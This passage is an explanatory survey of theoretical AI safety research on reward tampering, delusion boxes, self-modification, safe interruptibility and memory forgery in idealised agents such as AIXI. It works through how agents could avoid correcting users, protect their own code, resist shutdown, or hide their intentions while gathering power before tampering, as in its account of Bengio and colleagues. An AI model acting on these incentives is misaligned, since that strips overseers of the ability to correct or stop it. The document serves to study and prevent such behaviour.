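Everitt and colleagues tried to state exactly which incentive each design removes. They distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt its reward. It can change the *reward function*, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it can feed that program false information, as with the delusion box.

They analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*, which show what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

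An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. For an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, three kinds of path matter:

- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → accuracy of the sensor → observation → reward

Designers want the agent to use only the path through the state of the world. Removing the other two paths proves that the agent has no reason to tamper, however capable it is. Leaving one in place does not prove that the agent has a reason to tamper, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum in every state would gain nothing by changing that function, even if the path through it remained.

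The diagrams also show a milder incentive. If every path from some item to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the item can help the agent only by informing those decisions. The agent may then want to make the item more informative, but has no other reason to influence it.

### Judging plans with the present reward function

An agent can score all future states with its current reward function, which removes the path through the reward function. The realistic and ignorant agents do the same with their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

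Changing the reward function can still affect outcomes indirectly, through the agent's later actions. An agent that foresees this effect protects its current reward function, like the realistic agent, while one that ignores it is indifferent to the change, like the ignorant agent. That indifference was dangerous when the agent could wreck its own program, but here it is useful because it lets people correct the agent.

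Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. A user standing in the grid corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1.

| Design | What the agent does | Remaining reason to influence the reward function or its data |
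|---|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects both | To increase its reward |
| Uses the present function and foresees changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | To keep the function as it is |
| Uses the present function and ignores changes | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds | None |
| Infers the intended function from what the user provides | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds | To get better information |
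| Uses the function the user would have chosen had the agent followed a safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | To get better information |

The agent that ignores changes has the cleanest result, but it does not seek corrections. If the user stood far from its route, the agent would have no reason to detour and could keep collecting rocks.

Agents built on the last two designs can plan for future corrections. They can influence how much they know about the function they are trying to satisfy, but not the function itself. Their desire to learn more about it is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user for information.

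Each design also has a weakness. An agent that infers the intended function needs a rule for interpreting what the user does, and it cannot learn this rule from data because it never observes the intended reward. With a bad rule, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent that imagines a safe policy can learn from experience how the user makes corrections, but it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed that policy.

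Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn the intended function but ignore the effects of any change to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a fixed reward function and the agent would not resist.

The results for the two agents that use their present reward function rely on modification independence, the assumption behind the earlier theorems on self-modification. It appears in the diagrams as missing arrows. Part of the assumption is that the reward function contains no information about how the world works. This part matters only for the agent that foresees changes to the function, which might otherwise alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

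The choice between foreseeing and ignoring changes may already be implicit in common learning algorithms. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, account for changes. Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, may ignore them.

### Protecting the inputs to the reward function

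None of this stops an agent from feeding false observations to a reward function that it leaves intact. In a second grid, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the camera sees only four tiles. The agent can add a fake diamond to the picture by stepping on a special tile, as if it had taped a small photograph to the lens. Under its present reward function, the agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and walking to the goal area.

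A reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations can prevent tampering in principle. If some fixed plan reliably completes the task, the function can reward the agent only while it follows that plan. In the grid, the plan is to go one step up, then to the right, and then stop. But designers who knew the plan could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to detect success however the agent achieved it, which is difficult when the agent can corrupt the evidence.

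Universal agents that score whole histories also need a way to assign utility when some of the environment programs they consider predict only the first part of a history. Some researchers interpret this as a chance that the agent will die. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines how to assign utility in such cases as it extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions.

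Hibbard proposes a more practical approach, in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. The agent knows that it placed the fake diamonds, so they do not change its beliefs about the real ones, and it gains nothing from them.

This works only if the agent's beliefs track the real diamonds. In the grid they do, because adding a fifth fake clears the lens and the agent sees the true positions again, so it has to remember them to predict what it will see. If the tampering were permanent and the real diamonds never affected another observation, a model trained only to predict observations could stop tracking them without making any errors.

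The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent's model changed from one to the other, a fixed reward function would start to reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may preserve its model, or adjust the reward function to match the new model. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence its model, but its reward function may still misinterpret the beliefs.

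Everitt and colleagues conclude that a combined design, which scores beliefs with the present reward function and ignores future changes to both, has no reason to tamper with either the function or its inputs. Such an agent might still not do what its designers want, because the reward function may be badly chosen or the agent may cause harmful side effects. The conclusion requires that the reward function and the predictive model affect the world only through the agent's actions.

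## When the environment can rewrite the agent's code

An agent with a delusion box faces little danger as long as nothing can change its program. In the second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program as well as read it. The agents keep the box, so a reinforcement-learning agent can still fake a perfect reward, but only until something replaces its program. Its future reward therefore depends mainly on keeping that program intact.

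### The environment returns the next program

The inner environment now holds the agent's code, although the executor E still runs it from outside the world. Each action ⟨d, aᵉ, c′⟩ consists of a program for the box, an action in the inner environment, and the program that the agent proposes to run next. Each observation ⟨o″, c⟩ consists of the ordinary observation, which the box may have altered, and the program that E will run. The environment may return the proposed program or a different one.

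The agent's original program, c₀, picks the action with the highest value according to

(13) vₜ(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + vₜ(h′, c(h′))], where o = ⟨o″, c⟩ and h′ = hao

This is almost the same as equation (5), but c now comes from the observation instead of the action, so when the agent averages over possible observations, it also averages over the programs it might become. Suppose the agent proposes to keep its program, and expects a 90% chance that the environment will leave the program in place and a 10% chance that it will install a simpleton instead. The agent then gives 10% of the weight to futures in which the simpleton makes all the later choices.

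The survival agent gets a utility of 1 at every step where c = c₀ and 0 otherwise, and it looks ahead over the same window as the reinforcement-learning agent. The box can alter o″ but not the program that E runs, so the agent can't use the box to fake its survival. Ring and Orseau expect the agent not to use the box, because it needs accurate information about threats. An exception would be an environment that modifies any agent that doesn't use the box.

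### Too cautious to learn

Statement 5 is that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau describe one in which action 1 is safe, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. The deletion reduces utility by one unit, so it works like a punishment. Once the agent gives this environment enough weight, it never takes action 0 again. If the real environment stopped punishing action 0 after the agent's last attempt, the agent would never find out. Orseau's 2010 proof about AIXI uses the same technique.

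This caution can shorten the agent's life. Suppose the agent has ten steps left and assigns probability p to a different environment. In that environment, action 0 is harmless and leads to a shelter, and an agent without shelter permanently loses its program after seven steps. Taking action 0 is worth 10p + 9(1 − p), and avoiding it is worth 7p + 10(1 − p), so the agent takes it only if p is above 0.25. At p = 0.2, it keeps choosing action 1. The two environments look the same until the eighth step, when it is too late to reach the shelter.

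### When reward depends only on survival

Statement 6 is that, under certain conditions, the informed reinforcement-learning agent is equivalent to the informed survival agent. While the agent's program is intact, it makes the box output a reward of 1. If the environment installs a simpleton, the simpleton makes the box output 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is how the survival agent scores itself.

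In the running example, suppose the agent can choose between two jobs for its last ten steps, and collects the reward for a step only if its program survives that step intact. The dangerous job gives a reward of 1 per step, with a 90% chance of surviving each step. The safe job gives 0.6, with a 98% chance. On average, the program stays intact for 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.9, steps in the dangerous job and about 9.0 in the safe one.

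| Job | Value without the box | Value with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, 1 per step | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Safe, 0.6 per step | 5.4 | 9.0 |

Without the box, the agent accepts the danger for the higher reward. With the box, it gets a reward of 1 at every step it survives, so only safety affects the choice. It has no reason to do either job once it is in a safe place. Faking the reward doesn't take time away from defence, because d and aᵉ are separate parts of the same action.

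The equivalence applies to what the two agents do in the inner environment. They may use the box differently, since the survival agent's utility doesn't depend on reward. The equivalence depends on four conditions, each supporting one of the two steps.

| Condition | Step that needs it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The box can fix the reward and still pass on all other information | An intact program gets 1 | The agent may have to stop faking its reward in order to see a threat |
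| The agent is informed and acts optimally | An intact program gets 1 | An agent that hasn't discovered the box may be intact and earn only 0.6 |
| The only possible replacement is one particular simpleton | Only an intact program gets 1 | Another program might also set the reward to 1 |
| The simpleton makes the box output 0 | Only an intact program gets 1 | The environment might reward the simpleton, as in the Simpleton Gambit |

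The last condition is stricter than necessary. If the simpleton received 0.5 per step, the two jobs would be worth 7.9 and 9.5 with the box, and the agent would still choose the safer one. The conclusion fails when some replacement also receives the full reward. The reinforcement-learning agent protects its program only because its reward depends on it, so it would have no reason to resist if people installed an update that left the faked reward running. The survival agent would resist any change to its program.

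Ring and Orseau's definition and argument also differ slightly in timing. They define the survival agent's utility by the program that the environment returns at the end of a step, but their argument for Statement 6 uses the program that was running at the start. Counted from the start, the dangerous job gives 6.5 intact steps and the safe job 9.1, so the ranking is the same. However, losing the program on the last step of the window would reduce the survival agent's utility but not the reinforcement-learning agent's.

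Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave like the informed one in the limit. Their Statement 5 makes this doubtful, because an agent that values its survival may stop exploring before it has learned what the informed agent knows.

### Faking success or watching for danger

Unlike the reinforcement-learning agent, the goal-seeking agent generally blinds itself when it uses the box, so it can't see threats while it fakes success. Ring and Orseau think the agent will either find a safe state before using the box, or pursue its goal in the inner environment without the box. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

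Because the agent discounts later rewards, it has little reason to find shelter first. In the earlier example, it needed five steps to fake success, which was then worth 1/16. Suppose it could first spend two steps finding shelter, and would then have a 98% chance of surviving each of the seven steps. This plan is worth 0.98⁷/64, or about 0.014. Faking success immediately, with a 90% chance of surviving each step, is worth 0.9⁵/16, or about 0.037. The agent would look for shelter first only if its chance of surviving each unprotected step were below about 74%.

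For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau assume that a simpleton would let through the real observations, which are hard to predict. The agent therefore has reason to keep its program and use the box. But it has to look at the world to learn about threats, and looking causes prediction errors. They call this the agent's "cruel dilemma" and suspect it will find the box very appealing.

A calculation supports them. Suppose the agent predicts half of the real observations correctly. Its predictions do not depend on which program is running, so it scores 0.5 per step while it watches the world, and also 0.5 per step after it has lost its program. Constant watching is therefore no better than immediate death. Watching helps only if a short look makes a long blind period safer:

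- Staying blind for ten steps at 90% survival gives 7.9 correct predictions on average.
- Looking for one step to find shelter, at 98% survival throughout, gives about 9.0.
- If survival is already 98% and shelter would make it certain, looking first lowers the total from 9.5 to 9.4.

### The knowledge-seeking agent takes risks

Ring and Orseau's Statement 7 is that the informed knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. They argue for this using a simpler agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent would receive only predictable observations, so the simpler agent has to stay intact to get any utility, though staying intact does not guarantee it.

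The agent therefore accepts danger when there is something to learn. The survival agent would choose a sealed room with a 98% chance of surviving each step over a place with a 90% chance. This agent values the room at nothing if it contains no surprises, and values the other place at about 2.9 over ten steps if there is a surprise at every other step.

The threat of modification still makes the knowledge-seeking agent more timid than it is when its program is protected. This depends on what we assume a modified agent observes. In the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offered the knowledge-seeking agent highly complex observations if it became a simpleton, and the agent gave up its program to get them.

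### Death as missing probability

In these models, a dead agent's history continues and still earns utility. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

Martin and colleagues find this kind of death already present in AIXI's beliefs. Some environment programs stop producing output, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI therefore has to include them, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. In the example with three remaining programs, of weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, suppose the third would output nothing after action a. The probability of a 1 is then 1/2 and the probability of a 0 is 1/4, which leaves 1/4 missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the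 missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

Equation (2) multiplies the value of each observation by its probability, so missing probability adds nothing to the total. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent values death exactly as it would value a permanent state with a reward of 0. The designers did not choose this value, and it stays at 0 when they change the scale of the other rewards.

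Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, because it raises the value of every plan equally. If some plans end in death, they collect the constant for fewer steps. In the running example, moving the scale down changes the comparison between honest work and immediate death:

| Reward scale | Ten steps of honest work | Immediate death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
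| 0 to 1 | 6 | 0 | Work |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Work |
| −1 to 0 | −4 | 0 | Death |

Martin and colleagues prove that an informed agent avoids certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero. They also prove that it seeks death whenever it can if all its rewards are negative. Adding a large enough constant to every reward turns the suicidal agent into a self-preserving one, although its task and the ranking of its rewards have not changed.

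In Ring and Orseau's model, a change of scale would have no such effect, because the simpleton's reward is part of an observation and would shift along with all the other rewards.

Martin and colleagues suggest using the reward scale as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself much further. This would spare designers from defining a forbidden level of intelligence or enforcing a limit. But they would need to give the agent a safe way to destroy itself, and the agent may do a lot of damage in the attempt.

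### Surviving makes AIXI overconfident

A learning agent of this kind can never observe its own death, which distorts its estimate of the danger. Suppose AIXI initially considers two environments equally likely. They produce the same observations, but one kills the agent with probability 10% at each step and the other is safe. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After ten steps, AIXI gives that environment a probability of 26% and estimates its risk of dying at the next step at 2.6%, even if it is in the dangerous environment and the true risk is still 10%.

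Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it actually takes tends to zero, even in a dangerous environment. AIXI does not necessarily conclude that it is immortal, because it becomes confident that a risky action is safe only by taking it and surviving. If the only danger is a cliff and AIXI never jumps, it learns nothing about the cliff by surviving, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

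### Death or ignorance?

In their work on utility under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be interpreted as death. A program that stops producing output may have no further predictions to output, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. It could equally represent total ignorance about what comes next.

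An agent that takes this view needs another way to value the missing part, such as assuming the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so this assumption gives the same values as the death interpretation. With other reward scales, the two interpretations can lead to different choices.

Wyeth and Hutter describe an example in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, and the weight halves at each later step. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If the agent treats the ending as death, always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3, so it prefers action 1. If the agent treats the ending as ignorance of what follows, it assumes the worst continuation, which still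 gives 1 per step, the lowest reward in this environment. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

Under this rule, the agent also no longer chooses suicide. When rewards range from −1 to 0, it values an immediate end at −10 over ten steps, the worst possible continuation, compared with −4 for honest work. Wyeth and Hutter concede, however, that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

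### Learners that do not resist interruption

People may also have good reasons to override an agent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to do this repeatedly without teaching the agent to avoid being overridden. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats the problem as one part of corrigibility.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it earns 0. This lowers the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

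Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. During the interruption, the agent follows a policy its designers chose, such as stopping all movement. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, in the limit, it still acts as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because its estimates don't depend on the later actions that interruptions force on it. Sarsa's estimates do depend on those actions, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to interruptions.

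They show this with an agent whose discount factor is 0.5. It can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, for a total value of 1.8, or 1 per step by taking a route through a second state, for a total of 2. In the second state, an interruption can force it to take an action that pays 0. If this happens at least half the time, the route is worth no more than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay put. A small change to Sarsa removes the problem by making it update its estimates using an action it would have chosen without the interruption.

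Because AIXI may stop exploring too soon, Orseau and Armstrong adapted another universal agent. This agent has a list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, but sometimes explores at random. In deterministic computable environments, its average shortfall approaches zero over time despite the interruptions.

These guarantees require the stop button to be unreliable at first, because if interruptions always succeeded, the agent might never explore the situations in which they occur. For the universal agent, an interruption at step t can take effect with probability at most 1 − 1/log(t + 1). At that limit, using natural logarithms, the button still fails about 14% of the time after a thousand steps and 7% after a million.

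The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible accidents and the permanent loss of the agent's program, the main threat in Ring and Orseau's model. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right reward function, and they leave open whether every learning algorithm can be made safely interruptible. An interruption that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night, may need a different solution, because the agent should prepare for it.

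### From tampering to self-preservation

The agent in Statement 6 already has a working delusion box, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the prospect of tampering with rewards later is enough to make an agent protect itself now. They build on Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about how a learner could discover tampering.

Cohen had already argued that a far-sighted agent would tamper only after making sure nobody could interfere. Bengio and colleagues add that until then, it would hide its intentions and gather the power it needed. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but may realise, once grown, that it can simply take the fish.

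The running example shows why the agent would wait. Suppose it could tamper safely after five more steps of honest work. Working honestly and then tampering would be worth 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 = 8. If it tampered at once and had an even chance of being switched off before it received any reward, it could expect only 5.

In this example, an agent switched off after five steps would lose 5 units of future reward if it expected to tamper and 3 if it expected to keep working, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown in either case. The prospect of tampering has a greater effect on people's ability to change that incentive. While people control the reward, they can make cooperation more rewarding than resistance, but they lose this influence over an agent that expects to set its own reward.

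The argument assumes that the agent pursues reward, which Turner disputes. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agent may never have a chance to tamper during training but still work out later that control of the reward mechanism would have produced all its past rewards. This explains how a reward-seeking agent could start to tamper, but not why training would produce a reward-seeking agent. The agent must also plan far enough ahead. If it looked only five steps ahead in the example, it would not count any of the reward from tampering.

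Whether an agent has a reason to protect itself also depends on the value it assigns to being switched off. If its rewards run from −1 to 0 and it treats shutdown as missing probability, then shutdown and perfect tampering are both worth 0 per step, so it has no reason to protect itself. If it instead expects a low reward at every step after shutdown, it does have a reason.

A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it, so it has no reason to hide or to secure its computer first. It would value immediate tampering at 10 and waiting at 8, so it would tamper right away in plain view, where people could still stop it.

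## When the environment can rewrite the agent's memory

All the agents so far have had an accurate record of what they did and observed. Even an agent with a delusion box has a record of asking for its fake observations. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring instead let the environment write the history that the agent reads before each action. They put the agent's code back out of the environment's reach to study memory on its own.

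### A memory that the environment writes

After each action, the environment outputs a complete history, real or forged, which becomes the agent's memory m. At first, Orseau and Ring assume that the agent suspects nothing. It applies equations (1) to (3) to m as if m were the true history, just as people rarely wonder whether someone has altered their memories. Four terms describe the possible memories:

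| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | The memory has one entry for each step so far, and each new memory extends the last one without changing it |
| Counterfeit | The memory is not true |
| Policy-consistent | Every recorded action is the one the agent's policy would have chosen, given the record up to that point |
| Watch-consistent | The number of recorded steps equals the number of steps that really happened |

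The definition of a true memory must also require that the recorded actions match the ones the agent took, and the first theorem relies on this condition. Suppose an agent always chooses action 1, but the environment records a 0 each time. The memory grows by one entry per step and no earlier entry changes, so without this condition it would count as true although every recorded action is false. Observations need no such condition. The agent observes whatever the environment first writes down, so only a later change to an observation is a forgery.

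### Forgeries the agent could detect

According to Theorem 1, some memories are provably counterfeit. The agent can detect these by running its own policy on the recorded observations and checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions.

Suppose an agent starts with action 0 and then always repeats its latest observation. Its memory shows action 0, observation 1 and action 1. If the environment changes the recorded observation to 0, the record shows the agent responding to a 0 with a 1, which it would never do. The test can therefore expose a false observation as well as a false action. It fails if the environment also changes the second action to 0.

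The agent also needs a deterministic policy and unchanged code. If the agent acted at random, it could have chosen almost any action itself. If the environment could rewrite the code, an earlier program might have chosen the odd action.

A similar test could help a language model recognise words that someone else has put into its reply. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the model could either work out again what it would have said or consult a stored trace of what it had intended to say. The agent in the memory model has only the first option, because the environment writes everything the agent remembers.

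### Winding the agent back

Theorem 2 is that an environment can keep altering a memory while leaving it policy-consistent. For example, the environment could let the agent act normally for ten steps, then delete the last five from its memory and change the latest observation that remains. The shortened memory contains no response to that observation, so nothing in it conflicts with the agent's policy. If the environment repeats this every ten steps, the agent remembers only about 500 steps after 1,000.

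Orseau and Ring point out that the environment may learn more about the agent by rewriting its memory than the agent can detect. It can test how the agent responds to one observation, restore the agent's earlier memory, and try another. A seller with this power could find the highest price a buyer would accept, and the buyer would remember only one offer.

People may want an agent to forget for similar reasons. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses safety tests in simulated environments. These tests work only if the agent can't distinguish a simulation from real use, so it must also forget whether it has been in a simulation before. Another example is a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and must delete what it learned about the people it rejects.

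### Agents with a trustworthy watch

An agent that knew how many steps had passed would notice that its memory was too short. Orseau and Ring therefore ask how often an environment can forge memories that are both policy-consistent and watch-consistent.

| Agent | Forgeries that can pass both checks |
|---|---|
| Prediction-seeking (Statement 1) | Infinitely many in some environment |
| Reinforcement-learning (Statement 2) | Infinitely many in some environment |
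| Knowledge-seeking (Statement 3) | Only finitely many in any environment |

To pass the first check, the environment has to fill in what the agent would have done in a past that never happened. This is difficult because the environment is computable and a universal agent is not. But the prediction-seeking agent makes only a limited number of errors, and Orseau and Ring argue that its behaviour then becomes computable. For example, it might always choose action 1.

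The argument for Statement 1 starts with two simple environments, one where every observation is 0 and one where every observation is 1. Suppose the agent's behaviour has become computable in both by step 20. A third environment could show the agent zeros for twenty steps, then replace its memory with one in which every observation is 1, then with one in which every observation is 0, and keep switching forever. Each memory has the right length and contains the actions the agent would have taken given those observations.

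The first twenty actions are the hardest to forge because the environment never receives the actions the agent would have taken in the world of ones, and no general method can calculate them. However, a list of twenty actions is finite, so some program contains the right list. This proves that a suitable environment exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it.

Statement 2 uses the same construction. In some environments, the reinforcement-learning agent stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. Adding an exploration rule may not protect it, because the agent must still spend a growing share of its time collecting reward. If the environment can identify the steps spent collecting reward, it can forge the agent's memories during those steps.

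Orseau and Ring do not discuss the goal-seeking agent in this setting. It would probably be easy to fool after it reaches its goal, because it then always takes the same action.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool

The argument for Statement 3 is by contradiction. Suppose an environment could always predict the knowledge-seeking agent's next action. A second environment could then produce the same observations whenever the agent took the predicted action, and different ones otherwise. The agent would always take the predicted action, so it would never find out which of the two environments it was in. But Orseau proved that this agent explores well enough to become optimal. So no environment can keep predicting its actions, and an environment that can't predict them can't keep producing a false past that matches the agent's policy.

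Orseau and Ring caution that an environment might not need to predict anything if it could turn the true history into a false but consistent one by a mechanical rule. Swapping every 0 and 1 would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same and the swapped record would begin with the wrong one. A complete proof would have to exclude every other such rule.

The convergence proof also assumes a deterministic environment and an intact memory. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* shows that even in a deterministic environment, agents of this kind may fail to seek knowledge if the environment can stop producing observations.

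Even if Statement 3 is correct, it offers limited protection. A single forgery can replace the agent's entire past, and the number of forgeries, though finite, has no upper limit. The agent is unpredictable only because it is incomputable. A real agent is an ordinary program, so an environment with a copy of it and a fast enough computer could work out what it would have done.

### Keeping part of the memory safe

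An agent might try to protect its history by encrypting it. Orseau and Ring reply that this could work only if the environment gave the agent some way to write to its own memory, and the worlds of zeros and ones do not. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau says that hiding the memory can only delay attackers.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers it more realistic to assume that a small part of the memory is secure. The agent could keep secret keys there and use them to compute a short authentication code for the rest of its memory. If the environment edited that memory, the code would no longer match. However, the environment could still restore an old memory together with its old, valid code. To detect this, the agent would also need a secure count of the steps, which the trustworthy watch provides. The agent would then have a reason to defend the secure part of its memory against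 interference.

### When random choice beats every fixed rule

Theorem 3 is that in some environments, every deterministic reinforcement-learning agent does worse than an agent that acts at random. From here on, the memory can be any kind of record and does not have to look like a history. The proof describes an environment that works as follows:

1. After each of the first two steps, the environment gives the agent a reward of 0 and replaces its memory with a fixed "blank" record.
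2. The environment notes which action the agent took at step 2.
3. At every later step, it gives the agent a reward of 0 and the blank record if the agent repeats that action. If the agent takes any other action, it gives the agent a reward of 1 and a "success" record.

At step 3, a deterministic agent reads the same blank record as at step 2, so it takes the same action. It receives a reward of 0 and another blank record, and this continues forever. An agent that chooses evenly between two actions repeats the noted action half the time, so its average reward approaches 1/2.

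For |A| actions, Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average as 1/|A|, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* repeats this figure. This appears to be a slip, because the random agent fails only when it picks the one noted action, which has probability 1/|A|. The average should therefore be 1 − 1/|A|. The two formulas agree for two actions, but with ten actions the random agent averages 0.9, not 0.1. The correction strengthens the theorem, because the random agent's advantage then grows with the number of actions.

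In this environment, an agent can do better than choosing evenly. Suppose the actions are left and right, and the agent goes left with probability 90% when it reads the blank record and always goes right when it reads the success record. There is a 90% chance that the environment noted left, in which case the agent eventually tries going right, receives a reward of 1 and keeps going right forever. If the environment noted right, the agent's reward averages about 0.47. Its expected long-run average reward is therefore about 0.95.

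The randomness has to be genuine. A pseudo-random number generator calculates its output from a stored number, and if that number is in the agent's memory, the environment resets it too.

The agent in Theorem 3 needs randomness because it has forgotten its action at step 2. A deterministic agent that remembered this action could win from step 3 onward by choosing a different one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* compares the theorem to matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player can lose every time in that game, but the environment in Theorem 3 doesn't need to predict the agent.

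### What kind of forgetting calls for randomness

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, show more generally when random choice can help. In their main example, an absentminded driver must take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and missing both leads to a motel worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

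He gets 1 if he never exits and 0 if he always exits. If he continues at each exit with probability p, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Randomness helps because the same choice can come up twice on one trip, so p is multiplied by itself or by 1 − p. If each choice could come up only once, the expected value would be linear in each probability, and a probability of 0 or 1 would always be at least as good as any other. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that random choice can beat every fixed rule only if the agent may return to a situation without realising it, so an agent that has merely forgotten an earlier turn does not need randomness. They also show that, for any problem where such a return is possible, some set of payoffs makes random choice strictly better.

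Randomness makes up for only part of the lost memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe a world with two states that look the same. Each state has one right action, which earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, where the other action is right. The wrong action costs as much as the right one earns. With a reward of 1, the agent's results depend on how it chooses:

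| Policy | Reward per step after the first step |
|---|---|
| Always take the same action | −1 |
| Choose at random, with equal chances | 0 on average |
| Alternate between the two actions | 1 |

The third policy is the best, but the agent has to remember which action it took last.

### An agent that knows its memory may be false

Orseau and Ring then consider an agent that knows the environment can rewrite its memory. The agent can't be sure what it has done or how many steps have passed. Because of Theorem 3, they allow it to act at random. Its policy π(a | m) is the probability that it takes action a when its memory is m, and the best policy is the one with the highest value V(π):

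(14) V(π) = Σ_q ρ(q) · V_q(π, empty history)

(15) V_q(π, h) = Σₐ π(a | m) · Σₒ q(o | ha) · [w(t) · u(o) + V_q(π, hao)]

Here q(o | ha) is the probability that environment q outputs o, and m is the last output in h, or the empty memory at the start. The calculation follows the true history h, but the agent's choice depends only on m.

These equations evaluate a policy from the start, before the environment has written anything. An agent that reconsiders later may reach a different conclusion. For example, the absentminded driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. At an exit, he might reasonably believe there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If he then chose a new probability of continuing at this exit and any later one, he would choose 1/3, although he has learned nothing new.

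Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if the driver considers changing only his present choice and assumes he will follow the plan at any other exit. Exiting and continuing then have the same expected payoff, 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

Finding the best policy in advance is difficult even for small problems if the agent can forget. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that this task is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on all problems as they grow. A fast method does exist for agents that forget nothing.

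### How likely is a memory?

Equations (14) and (15) do not specify which environment the agent is probably in. To work this out from m, the agent needs to know how likely each environment is to produce m. The usual ρ(h) can't provide this because it applies only when h is a complete record starting at step 1, whereas the environment could have written m at any step, and perhaps more than once.

Orseau and Ring begin with an agent that only watches. For deterministic environments, they propose

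(16) P(m) = Σ_q ρ(q) · Σₜ w(t)/W, counting only the steps t at which q outputs m

where W is the sum of w(t) over all steps. Each environment contributes its prior weight times the weighted share of steps at which it outputs m. The agent can therefore compare environments without knowing the time.

Suppose two environments are equally likely at first. One always outputs m, and the other outputs it only at step 3. If the time steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the steps that output m have a total weight of 1 in the first environment and 1/8 in the second. An agent with memory m therefore gives the first environment a probability of 8/9.

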